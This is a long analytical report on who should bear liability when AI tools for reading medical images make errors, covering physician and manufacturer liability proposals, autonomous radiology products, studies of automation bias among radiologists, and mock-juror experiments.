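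Hospital record systems already make doctors click to confirm that they have read certain serious drug warnings, and the systems record the click. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would have the same legal effect. Many also wanted to correct the tool's errors, partly to protect other doctors' patients, but feared that a lawyer could use their feedback against them. One would enter only text copied from the medical notes. Another would email the medical director instead of using the built-in feedback button, because using the button might imply a duty to catch the system's mistakes. A third preferred not to tell patients about the AI, out of concern for their trust rather than for legal reasons.

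Mansi and colleagues say the physicians had a range of specialties, but they don't list them or mention any radiologists. They name medical imaging as a subject for further research. The study is small and records what doctors expect to do with an imaginary product. It can't show that radiologists behave this way. Choosing a drug also differs from reading a scan, because a prescriber has no equivalent of the image to check the advice against.

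If radiologists do share these fears, however, monitoring could suffer seriously, because it depends partly on what they report. A hospital that logs accepted and overridden outputs, as the American College of Radiology recommends, could discover from the log that its software misses thin bleeds. But a patient's lawyer could also use the log to show that the radiologist overrode a correct mark, and a radiologist who knows this has a reason not to override the software's marks.

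## The reformers' position: manufacturers and hospitals should answer

Reformers who think radiologists bear too much liability mostly start from the principle that whoever had the control to prevent an error should answer for it. If software reads a scan alone, this principle points to the manufacturer. If a radiologist also reads it, several parties share control, and reformers have proposed pooling the risk, holding the hospital liable for everyone involved, or compensating patients without determining who was at fault.

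### The American Medical Association's policy

Since 2019, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, has wanted developers to answer for autonomous AI. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution proposed by a member, reprints the AMA's current policy. Under this policy, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept this liability" when it arises directly from a system failure or misdiagnosis. They should also carry suitable insurance and accept the liability in their agreements with users.

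The AMA argues that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that the party best able to reduce the risk is often the developer, or the organization that bought or installed the software. The developer chooses the training data, tests the product and decides how certain the software must be before it calls a scan normal. If the developer also pays for mistakes, it has a financial reason to fix them, and each fix reaches every hospital that uses the product, whereas a judgment against one radiologist might change how a few colleagues work.

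Two other provisions of the policy cover software that a physician supervises. Under the first, a hospital or insurer that requires physicians to use an AI system, and in doing so prevents them from reducing the risk, should bear all the liability. Under the second, physicians who have no reason to know of concerns about a product's quality should not be liable for its performance. A radiologist whose hospital makes him sign AI drafts within seconds could appeal to the first provision. The second would help him less, because it covers the software's performance and not his own reading of the scan.

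Courts don't have to follow any of this. The American Medical Association (AMA) also represents the physicians who would benefit, and it doesn't apply its principle evenly. Its November 2024 report, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, describes a federal rule that requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by algorithms. The AMA strongly opposed the new liability for physicians. But a physician who picks the software for their own practice has some control over the risk of discrimination, so the AMA's own principle would seem to support a modest duty.

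The policy has a more basic limitation for radiology. Its clearest rule on developer liability applies to products that work without a physician, which the AMA would keep rare because it wants a qualified physician involved in medical decisions "with few exceptions". The rule doesn't cover the double miss, in which the AI and the radiologist who was supposed to check it both miss a finding.

### A promise from the maker of an eye test

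Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who invented IDx-DR, said the company would take responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors and that it carried malpractice insurance. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorized in 2018. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) defend manufacturer responsibility for such errors as a general rule.

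The argument is persuasive in this setting because most family doctors can't read retinal photographs well enough to check the result. They would be held responsible for a judgment they can't make. The argument is less persuasive for a radiologist who has a head CT in front of him and can check the result himself, but it still applies if he never sees the scan.

Abràmoff and colleagues limit the promise to harm from the system's output when people use the system properly and on-label. The original label covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and it specified the camera. The promise would not cover harm to other patients a clinic photographed, harm from forgetting to refer a patient after a correct warning, or harm from glaucoma, which the system doesn't look for.

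The value of a company's promise to accept liability also depends on what the promise covers. In the trial behind its authorization, the system missed about 13% of the patients it should have flagged. A company that promised to pay for every harmful miss would take on far more liability than a careful doctor has under negligence law. If it promised to pay only when a court found its product defective, the promise would add little beyond the assurance that an insurer stood behind it. Patients are not usually parties to the agreement between a manufacturer and a clinic, so they may depend on the clinic to enforce it.

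### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

In March 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced European certification for ChestLink, the first autonomous product in radiology. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, quotes the product's intended use. If ChestLink confidently classifies a chest X-ray as having no "actionable radiological findings", it generates the report and no radiologist reads the image. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified ChestLink in class IIb. Hardian Health found no peer-reviewed evidence on ChestLink's performance at the time.

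According to a press release from Oxipit (2022), researchers in Finland ran ChestLink on 10,000 X-rays from primary care and found a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. Here sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software does not clear, and specificity is the share of normal ones that it clears. If 2,000 of another 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, ChestLink would clear 2,912 normal X-rays and 4 abnormal ones at those rates, and radiologists would read the remaining 7,084. About one automatic report in 730 would be wrong, though the Finnish researchers found no critical findings among the abnormal X-rays it cleared in their study. AuntMinnie reported in 2023 that a Danish group had tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients and concluded that it could remove up to 28% of the normal ones from the workflow.

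Both studies measured what the software would have done. The best-documented example of routine use is Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Vilnius that uses ChestLink for occupational health checks on mostly healthy people. Oxipit reports that the software clears about 80% of these X-rays, and that the examining physician can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. But reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. If the radiologist signs after the patient has left and without looking at the image, the signature can't protect the patient, but a lawyer could still use it to name the radiologist as a defendant.

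Elsewhere, hospitals have been more cautious. Oxipit recommends three stages in *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. The software first runs on old X-rays, then drafts reports under supervision, and only then reports alone. In Norway, the Vestre Viken health trust began a pilot in which ChestLink drafts reports on normal X-rays for radiologists, with autonomous use as a future goal (Oxipit, 2025). Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that autonomous reporting is currently illegal in the UK because the radiation regulations require a human operator to sign the final report.

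### Vara and normal mammograms

Vara's September 2026 certificate extended this model to breast screening, where a missed cancer may grow until the next round. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026) reproduces the company's press release, which lists the product as class IIb and states that any rollout is subject to national guidelines. The release names neither a notified body nor a screening program that has adopted the autonomous mode. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote in a company post that programs would not adopt it "tomorrow, and they are not meant to".

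In PRAIM, the large German study of AI-supported reading that Vara cites, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software. However, Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported that the 119 radiologists chose when to use it, and MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study. The retrospective work of Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, is a closer match to the autonomous mode. They let the software decide the cases it was confident about and refer the rest to radiologists. Alone, the software was less accurate than unaided radiologists, but in one version of the combined system, sensitivity rose by 4.0 and 2.6 percentage points on two sets of mammograms, and the software handled more than 60% of them by itself. This result on past mammograms suggests that software can safely take some cases even if it isn't the better reader overall, provided that it can identify the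 easy ones.

Vara credits its certificate largely to the monitoring system that can return a site to full human reading. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* describes this as "Continuous oversight, run by us". The company sets each site's operating point, which determines how readily the software classifies a mammogram as normal, and adjusts it as data come in. Hospitals learn about the findings and decisions in review sessions.

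Muff compares the arrangement to an autopilot that tells experienced pilots when to take back control. The crash of Air France Flight 447 makes that comparison less reassuring than he probably intended. A screening center would have longer than the four minutes that crew had, but it would need enough radiologists to take back the work, and it might not have them if it had cut staff because the software was reading most of the mammograms. The hospital is responsible for keeping enough radiologists, so it can't leave all responsibility for oversight with Vara.

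### Did liability move with the work?

Control has moved toward the manufacturers. When ChestLink or Vara's software clears an image, the company has chosen the threshold and no radiologist has a chance to catch an error. If responsibility follows control, the company should usually pay when its software misses something it should have found.

There is little public evidence that either company has agreed to this. Vara's press release and Muff's post discuss safety at length without mentioning liability. Hardian Health could "only assume" that Oxipit was ready to take full liability for ChestLink. European device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential product liability, in proportion to the risk class, type of device and size of the company. This makes patients who win their claims more likely to be paid, but doesn't make those claims easier to win.

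Nash and colleagues found the position in the UK similarly unsettled. Instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional who uses it responsible for all resulting decisions, which makes little sense if no professional uses it on the scan. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. Nash and colleagues expect court cases to help settle the matter, so the first injured patients would have to sue without knowing whom the law will hold liable.

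Suppose the hospital in the case of the unread head CT had bought software certified to report such scans without a radiologist. The manufacturer would be the natural defendant if it had tested the software on too few thin bleeds, but the hospital would be a better one if it had ignored a warning that its new scanner made the software less reliable. Neither would have a good reason to pass the claim to the radiologist on duty.

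### Pools and hospitals

With supervised software, it is harder to say who had control. In the double miss, the manufacturer could have trained the software better, the hospital could have allowed more time, and the radiologist could have looked again. A court can divide the damages among them, but only after expensive arguments about what each contributed.

Smith and Fotheringham (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, propose "risk pooling" to avoid much of this argument. As an alternative to lawsuits, clinicians and software companies would share the risk through insurance, which would pay injured patients quickly. Smith and Fotheringham expect that in England and Wales a clinician would currently bear the liability for letting a faulty output reach a patient, and they doubt that this is fair. They want the law to recognize that software companies also owe patients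 a duty of care.

A pool would also combine claims from many hospitals, which might reveal that one product keeps missing thin bleeds even when no single hospital has seen more than one case. Mudgal and Das (2019), in *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology*, ask for a root-cause analysis of every error, with the results sent to the company, and a pool could make that a condition of membership. The main objection is that sharing the cost of errors gives each member less reason to prevent them. Insurers partly solve this by charging more to members with bad records, but then the pool has to decide who caused each error, a dispute it was meant to avoid.

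Under enterprise liability, the patient would claim against the hospital alone. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler developed the idea for American hospitals in the early 1990s. It goes further than vicarious liability because it also covers doctors the hospital doesn't employ and protects all doctors from being sued. It suits radiology AI because the hospital typically buys the software, sets the workload and decides whether radiologists see the scan before the software's draft. But a hospital that pays for every error will want more say in how radiologists work. It might press them to follow the software whenever disagreeing looks risky, which would undermine the independence that makes their review useful.

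### One award under four rules

Suppose the patient in the double miss wins $500,000. The radiologist belongs to an independent practice, so the hospital is not vicariously liable for him. Each year, the manufacturer could prevent one such award by spending $300,000 on retraining its software, or the hospital could prevent it by spending $200,000 on extra reading time. In the pool, the manufacturer pays half of each award and 1,000 radiologists split the other half. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out legal costs and damage to reputations.

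| Who is liable | Who pays the $500,000 | Does retraining pay off for the manufacturer? | Does extra reading time pay off for the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | His insurer | No, it saves nothing | No, it saves nothing |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer | Yes, it saves $500,000 | No, it saves nothing |
| Equal pool | The manufacturer pays $250,000 and each radiologist $250 | No, it saves only $250,000 | No, it saves nothing |
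| Hospital | The hospital | No, unless the hospital pays for it | Yes, it saves $500,000 |

When the radiologist alone is liable, he has a strong reason to search more carefully but can't buy either improvement. The pool is fairer to him, but no one makes either improvement, although both cost less than the injury. If the same retraining also prevented an award at a second hospital in the pool, however, the manufacturer would save $500,000 and would go ahead. Software errors tend to repeat wherever the product runs, so manufacturers may have more reason to act than a single case suggests.

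Enterprise liability works best here because extra reading time happens to be cheaper than retraining the AI. If retraining were the only remedy that worked, the hospital would have to pay the manufacturer to do it or find a better product. A large hospital group could probably do that, but a rural hospital with one supplier might just pay the damages awards.

### Compensation without fault

Under no-fault compensation, injured patients can be paid without proving that anyone was careless. In the best-known scheme, New Zealand's, a public fund pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings after an injury from medical treatment, including some injuries from wrong or late diagnosis. In return, patients largely give up the right to sue for compensatory damages.

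This would help most when nobody did anything wrong. A patient whose bleed was too faint for either the software or a competent radiologist to detect might get nothing under negligence law, even though she has the same needs as a patient whose radiologist was careless. Radiologists might also report software errors more freely if a report couldn't expose them to a lawsuit.

A no-fault scheme still has to determine what harm the error caused. The woman with the head injury might have suffered some brain damage even with a prompt report, and someone would have to estimate how much. Paying more patients also costs more, unless each receives less. And if taxpayers fund the scheme, an error costs the manufacturer and the hospital nothing directly, so regulators would have to replace the pressure that now comes from lawsuits. A levy on each scan that AI reads, set higher for products with more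 claims, would restore some of that pressure.

### What patients could lose

The case for relieving physicians of liability is weaker if doing so also removes them from the patient's care. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. An automatic report could be correct about the image and still falsely reassure the referring doctor.

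A hospital could name a doctor to answer questions about automatic reports and arrange further tests, so that someone stays in charge of follow-up, while the manufacturer insured the readings. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow in which the referring clinician can ask a radiologist to review any X-ray that the AI has cleared. They also suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, because the usual audits depend on a radiologist being there to disagree with the software.

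Manufacturers may also pass the cost on. If one automatic report in 100,000 led to a $500,000 award, insurance would add about $5 to the price of each report. The price would then reflect the harm, and a safer product could undercut its rivals, so this isn't a serious objection by itself. A more worrying possibility is that a company could narrow the label to promise less, or use its contract to return the liability to the hospital. A small company might also fail before a claim arrives, since a missed cancer can take years to be discovered.

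Both sides have money at stake. Oxipit and Vara sell products that save radiologists' time, and the imaging software company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in a deal due to close in March 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* markets ChestLink to departments ready to take normal X-rays off the radiologist's list. Hospital executives could save on salaries, and the head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace many radiologists. Rishi Seth, the neuroradiologist who answered him in the AuntMinnie opinion piece on replacing radiologists, is an executive at Rad AI, which sells reporting software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals needed fewer of them. The companies' financial interest is a reason for some caution about their accuracy figures. A written, insured promise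 to pay for misses would be more convincing, because it would cost the companies money if the figures were wrong.

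## Can a reviewing radiologist catch the AI's errors?

Most people in this debate would hold radiologists responsible for errors they could fairly have been expected to catch, but disagree about how many errors that covers. In the societies' 2024 statement, Brady and colleagues assume that users typically notice the software's failures before they sign a report, although they concede elsewhere in it that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI catch each other's mistakes. The FDA doubts that users can readily detect the software's failures.

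### Why two checks add less than they seem to

Software can mislead a radiologist in two ways. In an error of commission, the radiologist follows a wrong output, for example by recalling a patient because the software marked harmless tissue. In an error of omission, the radiologist misses something because the software did not flag it. Errors of omission are harder to catch because the radiologist has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the software.

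If software misses 10% of cancers and radiologists also miss 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% will escape both. But the correct formula is

chance that both miss = *m* × *r*

where *m* is the AI's miss rate and *r* is the radiologist's miss rate on the cases that the AI missed. With invented figures, an *r* of 10% does give 1%, but an *r* of 50% gives 5%. The review still halves the number of missed cancers in that case, but five times as many get through as the simple calculation predicts.

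One reason for *r* to be high is that some findings are hard for everyone. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared AI with human readers. The AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, or 4% of the total. The median human error rate on those 13 was 62.6%, so a typical human reader would have caught fewer than half of them. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of roughly 2.5%.

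AI and human readers don't miss all the same cancers. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed, which suggests that their weaknesses partly differ. But the researchers chose these 26 cancers because the AI and the human readers had disagreed about them, so the sample left out cancers that both had missed.

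The other reason is that the software can change how the radiologist reads. An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, described by Bernstein's team in the chest X-ray study discussed below, separates this effect from the difficulty of the cases. On mammograms where detection software had missed a cancer, readers working without the software recognized the cancer 46% of the time, while those who saw its output recognized it 21% of the time. In the formula, *r* was already 54% because the cases were hard, and rose to 79% when readers saw no mark. If the software missed 10% of cancers, both the software and the reader would miss 5.4% of cancers when the reader worked without its output, and 7.9% when the reader saw it.

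Better software lowers *m*, but it doesn't necessarily lower the joint miss rate by as much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an old and a new version of a mammography product. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result, the share was almost unchanged (45.0% before, 44.5% after). The upgrade helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding. No upgrade could catch every interval cancer, because some are invisible at screening, but the result suggests that the errors that remain in better software may be the ones radiologists are least able to correct.

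### The 2023 experiments

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

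When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The 11 inexperienced readers had been reading mammograms for an average of only five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

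These figures show that AI suggestions influence radiologists' ratings, but they overstate how much harm a real product would do. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the tool was simulated and that its error rate of 12 in 40 makes it hard to generalize the results to practice.

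In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays without AI in one session. In the other three, they saw a label of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from an AI program. The researchers made 12 of the labels wrong. They also varied whether the radiologists thought the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and whether a box outlined the suspicious area.

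| Condition | Missed, among 4 cancers labeled "normal" | Sent for CT, among 8 cancer-free patients labeled "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI label shown | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The left-hand column is the most important evidence here on errors of omission. The radiologists missed almost none of these four cancers without AI, so the cancers were not hard to see. With a false "normal" label, the same radiologists missed between a fifth and a third.

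Keeping the AI's result on file also seemed to make people more reluctant to disagree with it. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms but not for missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels legally safer. If so, fear of liability makes the review worse, because a radiologist who agrees with the software to protect himself is no longer checking it. This is a guess, though, because the readers in the experiment had no patients and could not be sued.

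The study had only five readers for those four cancers after the researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, so the true miss rate without AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 16%. The session with boxes always came last, so practice with the images may explain part of its better result.

### Do the effects hold with current tools?

Researchers have tested real products since 2023, and experience seems to protect radiologists better against a real product's false alarms than against the invented errors used in 2023. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial software that marks aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. The software put at least one false mark on half of the scans.

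Without the software, inexperienced readers were certain in 63.3% of their readings that the spot it falsely marked was normal. With the software, that share fell to 23.3%, while the figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. The software also raised the share of real aneurysms that inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%. But the study was designed to examine false marks, not misses. Many of its readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might overlook.

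*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring review itself. Four radiologists checked mammograms that either a commercial AI product or another radiologist had read first. The sample contained 220 women and 95 cancers, and each radiologist read every case once. Across AI and human first readers, the reviewers caught 20 of 52 missed cancers and cleared 193 of 394 false alarms. They also dismissed 13 correct AI marks, so review added a net of only seven correct detections in 368 readings of breasts with cancer.

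When the first reading was equally wrong, the odds that reviewers corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a colleague, mostly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. This is evidence against the idea that radiologists simply defer to machines. However, the final reading found 85.2% of cancers when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. At least one of the researchers worked for the AI's manufacturer. They had also set the AI's threshold specially for the study, so a hospital using the product differently might get other results.

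Evidence from routine practice is more realistic but harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, the German study in which radiologists using AI found more cancers overall. Among examinations the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 when they could see the AI's output and 25 in 107,164 when they could not. At the rate without the AI's output, they would have found about 36 cancers in the first group instead of 20. Automation bias might explain the difference, but the radiologists chose when to use the software and may have used it on easier cases. The number of cancers is also small.

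*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones, and their rate of disagreement with it fell substantially over time, then leveled off. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have started checking less carefully. A hospital that sees disagreement falling in its own logs can't tell which has happened without checking the patients' actual diagnoses.

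There is much less evidence on AI-drafted reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) planted errors in some simulated drafts and found that radiologists worked faster without becoming less accurate. This is encouraging, but the pilot compared only about 30 reports written from drafts with about 30 written from an ordinary template. The paper does not claim to prove that radiologists stay vigilant, and it calls for larger trials with real drafts.

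Other studies have assessed the drafts themselves. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 12.3% of AI-written reports contained a sentence with an error, compared with 11.0% of radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which evaluators found omissions in 18.5% of AI drafts and 17.8% of radiologists' reports. Drafts about as good as a colleague's reports could save a lot of work, but they contain few obvious mistakes to keep the radiologist alert. These studies did not test whether a reviewing radiologist would find the omissions. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI text makes automation bias worse.

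### The Swedish trial

The best evidence for AI-supported reading comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening program. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with the usual two radiologists. In both groups, the readers correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

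In these percentages, a missed cancer is one that appeared as an interval cancer. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*) and missed 82 (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Without AI, radiologists found 262 and missed 93. The 12% difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the results met the researchers' goal of showing that AI support would not produce over 20% more interval cancers than standard reading.

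The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, by scoring each mammogram from 1 to 10 and using the score to decide how many radiologists would read it. The first report on the trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), gives the breakdown for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score the mammograms of 306 of them.

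| AI risk score | Examinations | Readers | AI marks on the image | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One radiologist | None | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One radiologist | After an initial look | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two radiologists | After an initial look | 208 |

Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start. Lång and colleagues wanted it to bias them, making them slower to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook a cancer in women with high ones. The overall results suggest that this worked, and a patient would have good reason to prefer screening with AI.

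But the trial doesn't show that radiologists catch the cancers that the AI scores too low. The total can improve because the software flags cancers that two radiologists would have overlooked, even if the single reader of a low-scoring mammogram corrects very few of the software's mistakes. To measure those corrections, the researchers would need to count the interval cancers with low scores and check how many were visible on the original mammogram. In earlier studies, the same software version gave the top score to only 45% of interval cancers. If that held in Sweden, many of the missed cancers were in mammograms that only one radiologist read.

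Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate stayed the same. That is evidence about errors of commission, in which a radiologist acts on a false alarm from the software. Radiologists did overrule its alarms, recalling only 38.9% of the women in its highest risk category, roughly the top 1%. But the false-positive rate does not measure errors of omission, in which a radiologist misses a cancer because the software did not flag it.

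A radiologist would have to read about 5,000 mammograms with AI scores from 1 to 7 to find one cancer. At 50 an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, that is 100 hours of reading. If he misses the cancer, a lawyer can point out that he had the image in front of him. But the screening program had also told him that the woman was at low risk, to make him less ready to recall her. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow as people come to regard it as safe.

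### When radiologists ignore correct output

Radiologists also disregard correct AI predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. If a radiologist and an AI both respond to the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

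*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports something similar from a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. Half of them trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Used this way, the tool could rarely correct a radiologist's mistake. But in the double miss on the head CT, its agreement could reassure the radiologist that he had missed nothing.

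The radiologists surveyed had some reason to distrust the tool. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and about a third said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Rejecting many of the AI's marks is therefore not necessarily careless. But in the pulmonary embolism study, later scans confirmed radiologists' decisions less often when they had rejected a positive AI result than when they had diagnosed a clot the AI missed, which suggests that some of the rejected findings were real.

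The same person can be prone to both under-reliance and automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found signs that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. A radiologist who has spent a month dismissing one product's false alarms may ignore its next correct mark, then accept a wrong "normal" from another product that has always seemed reliable. Telling radiologists to trust AI less would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

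### What might improve the review

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output is probably the best safeguard. It lets the radiologist form an independent opinion, and a record of that opinion would show later whether the software changed it. Reading first may also matter to jurors. In the Swedish trial, which used a partial version of this safeguard, radiologists saw the AI's score immediately but didn't see its marks until the end of the reading. None of these experiments directly compared reading before seeing the AI's output with reading after, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

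Reading the images before seeing the AI's output removes the software's influence on that first reading, but it doesn't make a hard finding easier to spot. In the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, removing that influence entirely would at best have lowered the miss rate from 79% to 54%. The AI can also still affect radiologists' judgment once they see its output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence and not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. A radiologist who has missed a finding might just become more confident that nothing is there.

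A single overall error rate does not help much with a particular scan. Bernstein's readers knew roughly how accurate the program was supposed to be, and the false labels still misled them. The reviewers in Sossavi's study received a summary of the AI's performance and its common failures, yet they failed to catch most of the missed cancers. A more specific warning, such as that the software often misses bleeds thinner than 4 mm, might work better because it tells the radiologist what to look for. In Sossavi's study, telling reviewers whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%, so hospitals should at least make clear which parts of a report came from software.

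According to RSNA, Dratsch also recommends showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The recommendation on accountability supports the societies' argument that responsibility keeps people alert. But Bernstein found that readers who expected a permanent record were more likely to follow false alarms. Accountability seems more likely to help if radiologists have to answer for the care they took, whether or not they agreed with the software.

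Time per case is the least studied of these measures, although it may be the most important. With the aneurysm software, average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. Some of that saving is surely harmless, because the software finds things quickly. But a radiologist who searches the whole scan independently and then considers the AI's marks will not save much time, and may need more than before. A hospital therefore can't count on both the full saving and a full second check. None of these experiments gave some readers more time than others, so it is unknown how much an extra minute would improve accuracy.

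### Where the radiologist has a fair chance

Experienced radiologists usually have a fair chance to reject a false mark, because they can examine the spot and compare it with what they know about the patient. They usually have a fair chance to accept a correct mark too, unless there are too many false alarms to handle. Trainees have less chance of rejecting false marks, so a department that lets them read alone with AI should expect more unnecessary follow-up.

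Whether a radiologist can catch something that detection software missed depends on what competent radiologists would see without AI. If most would also have missed it, as with the 13 lesions that the mammography AI failed to locate, the radiologist had no fair chance of catching it, even though he signed the report. If nearly all would have found it, as with Bernstein's four cancers, he could have prevented the error. But whoever decided to show him a "normal" label before he had looked made the miss much more likely and should share the responsibility. The thin bleed on the head CT could be either kind of miss. A hospital could find out by giving the scan, mixed in with others, to several radiologists who know nothing about the case or the AI's result.

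Radiologists reviewing a draft report have a fair chance of catching the AI's errors if they study the scan first and have enough time. They probably don't if they start from the draft and have only seconds to approve it, although no large study has measured this with real drafts. They have no fair chance of preventing harm from an unflagged or unread scan.

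## Whom do mock jurors blame?

The critics' charge depends first on whether people or courts actually hold radiologists responsible for errors they had no fair chance to catch. Because few precedents involve imaging AI, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. The most widely quoted result comes from cases in which the AI was right and the radiologist overruled it, so it is weak evidence about who gets blamed when the AI is wrong.

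### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The psychologist Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with false "normal" labels, and his colleagues published the main radiology study of mock jurors in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, describe the participants as 1,334 English-speaking adults living in the United States. In the study, 652 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The patient or family sued, and each participant answered one yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?"

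The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each case. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either detected the abnormality that the radiologist had missed or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI's results were wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who found against the radiologist in each version.

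| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

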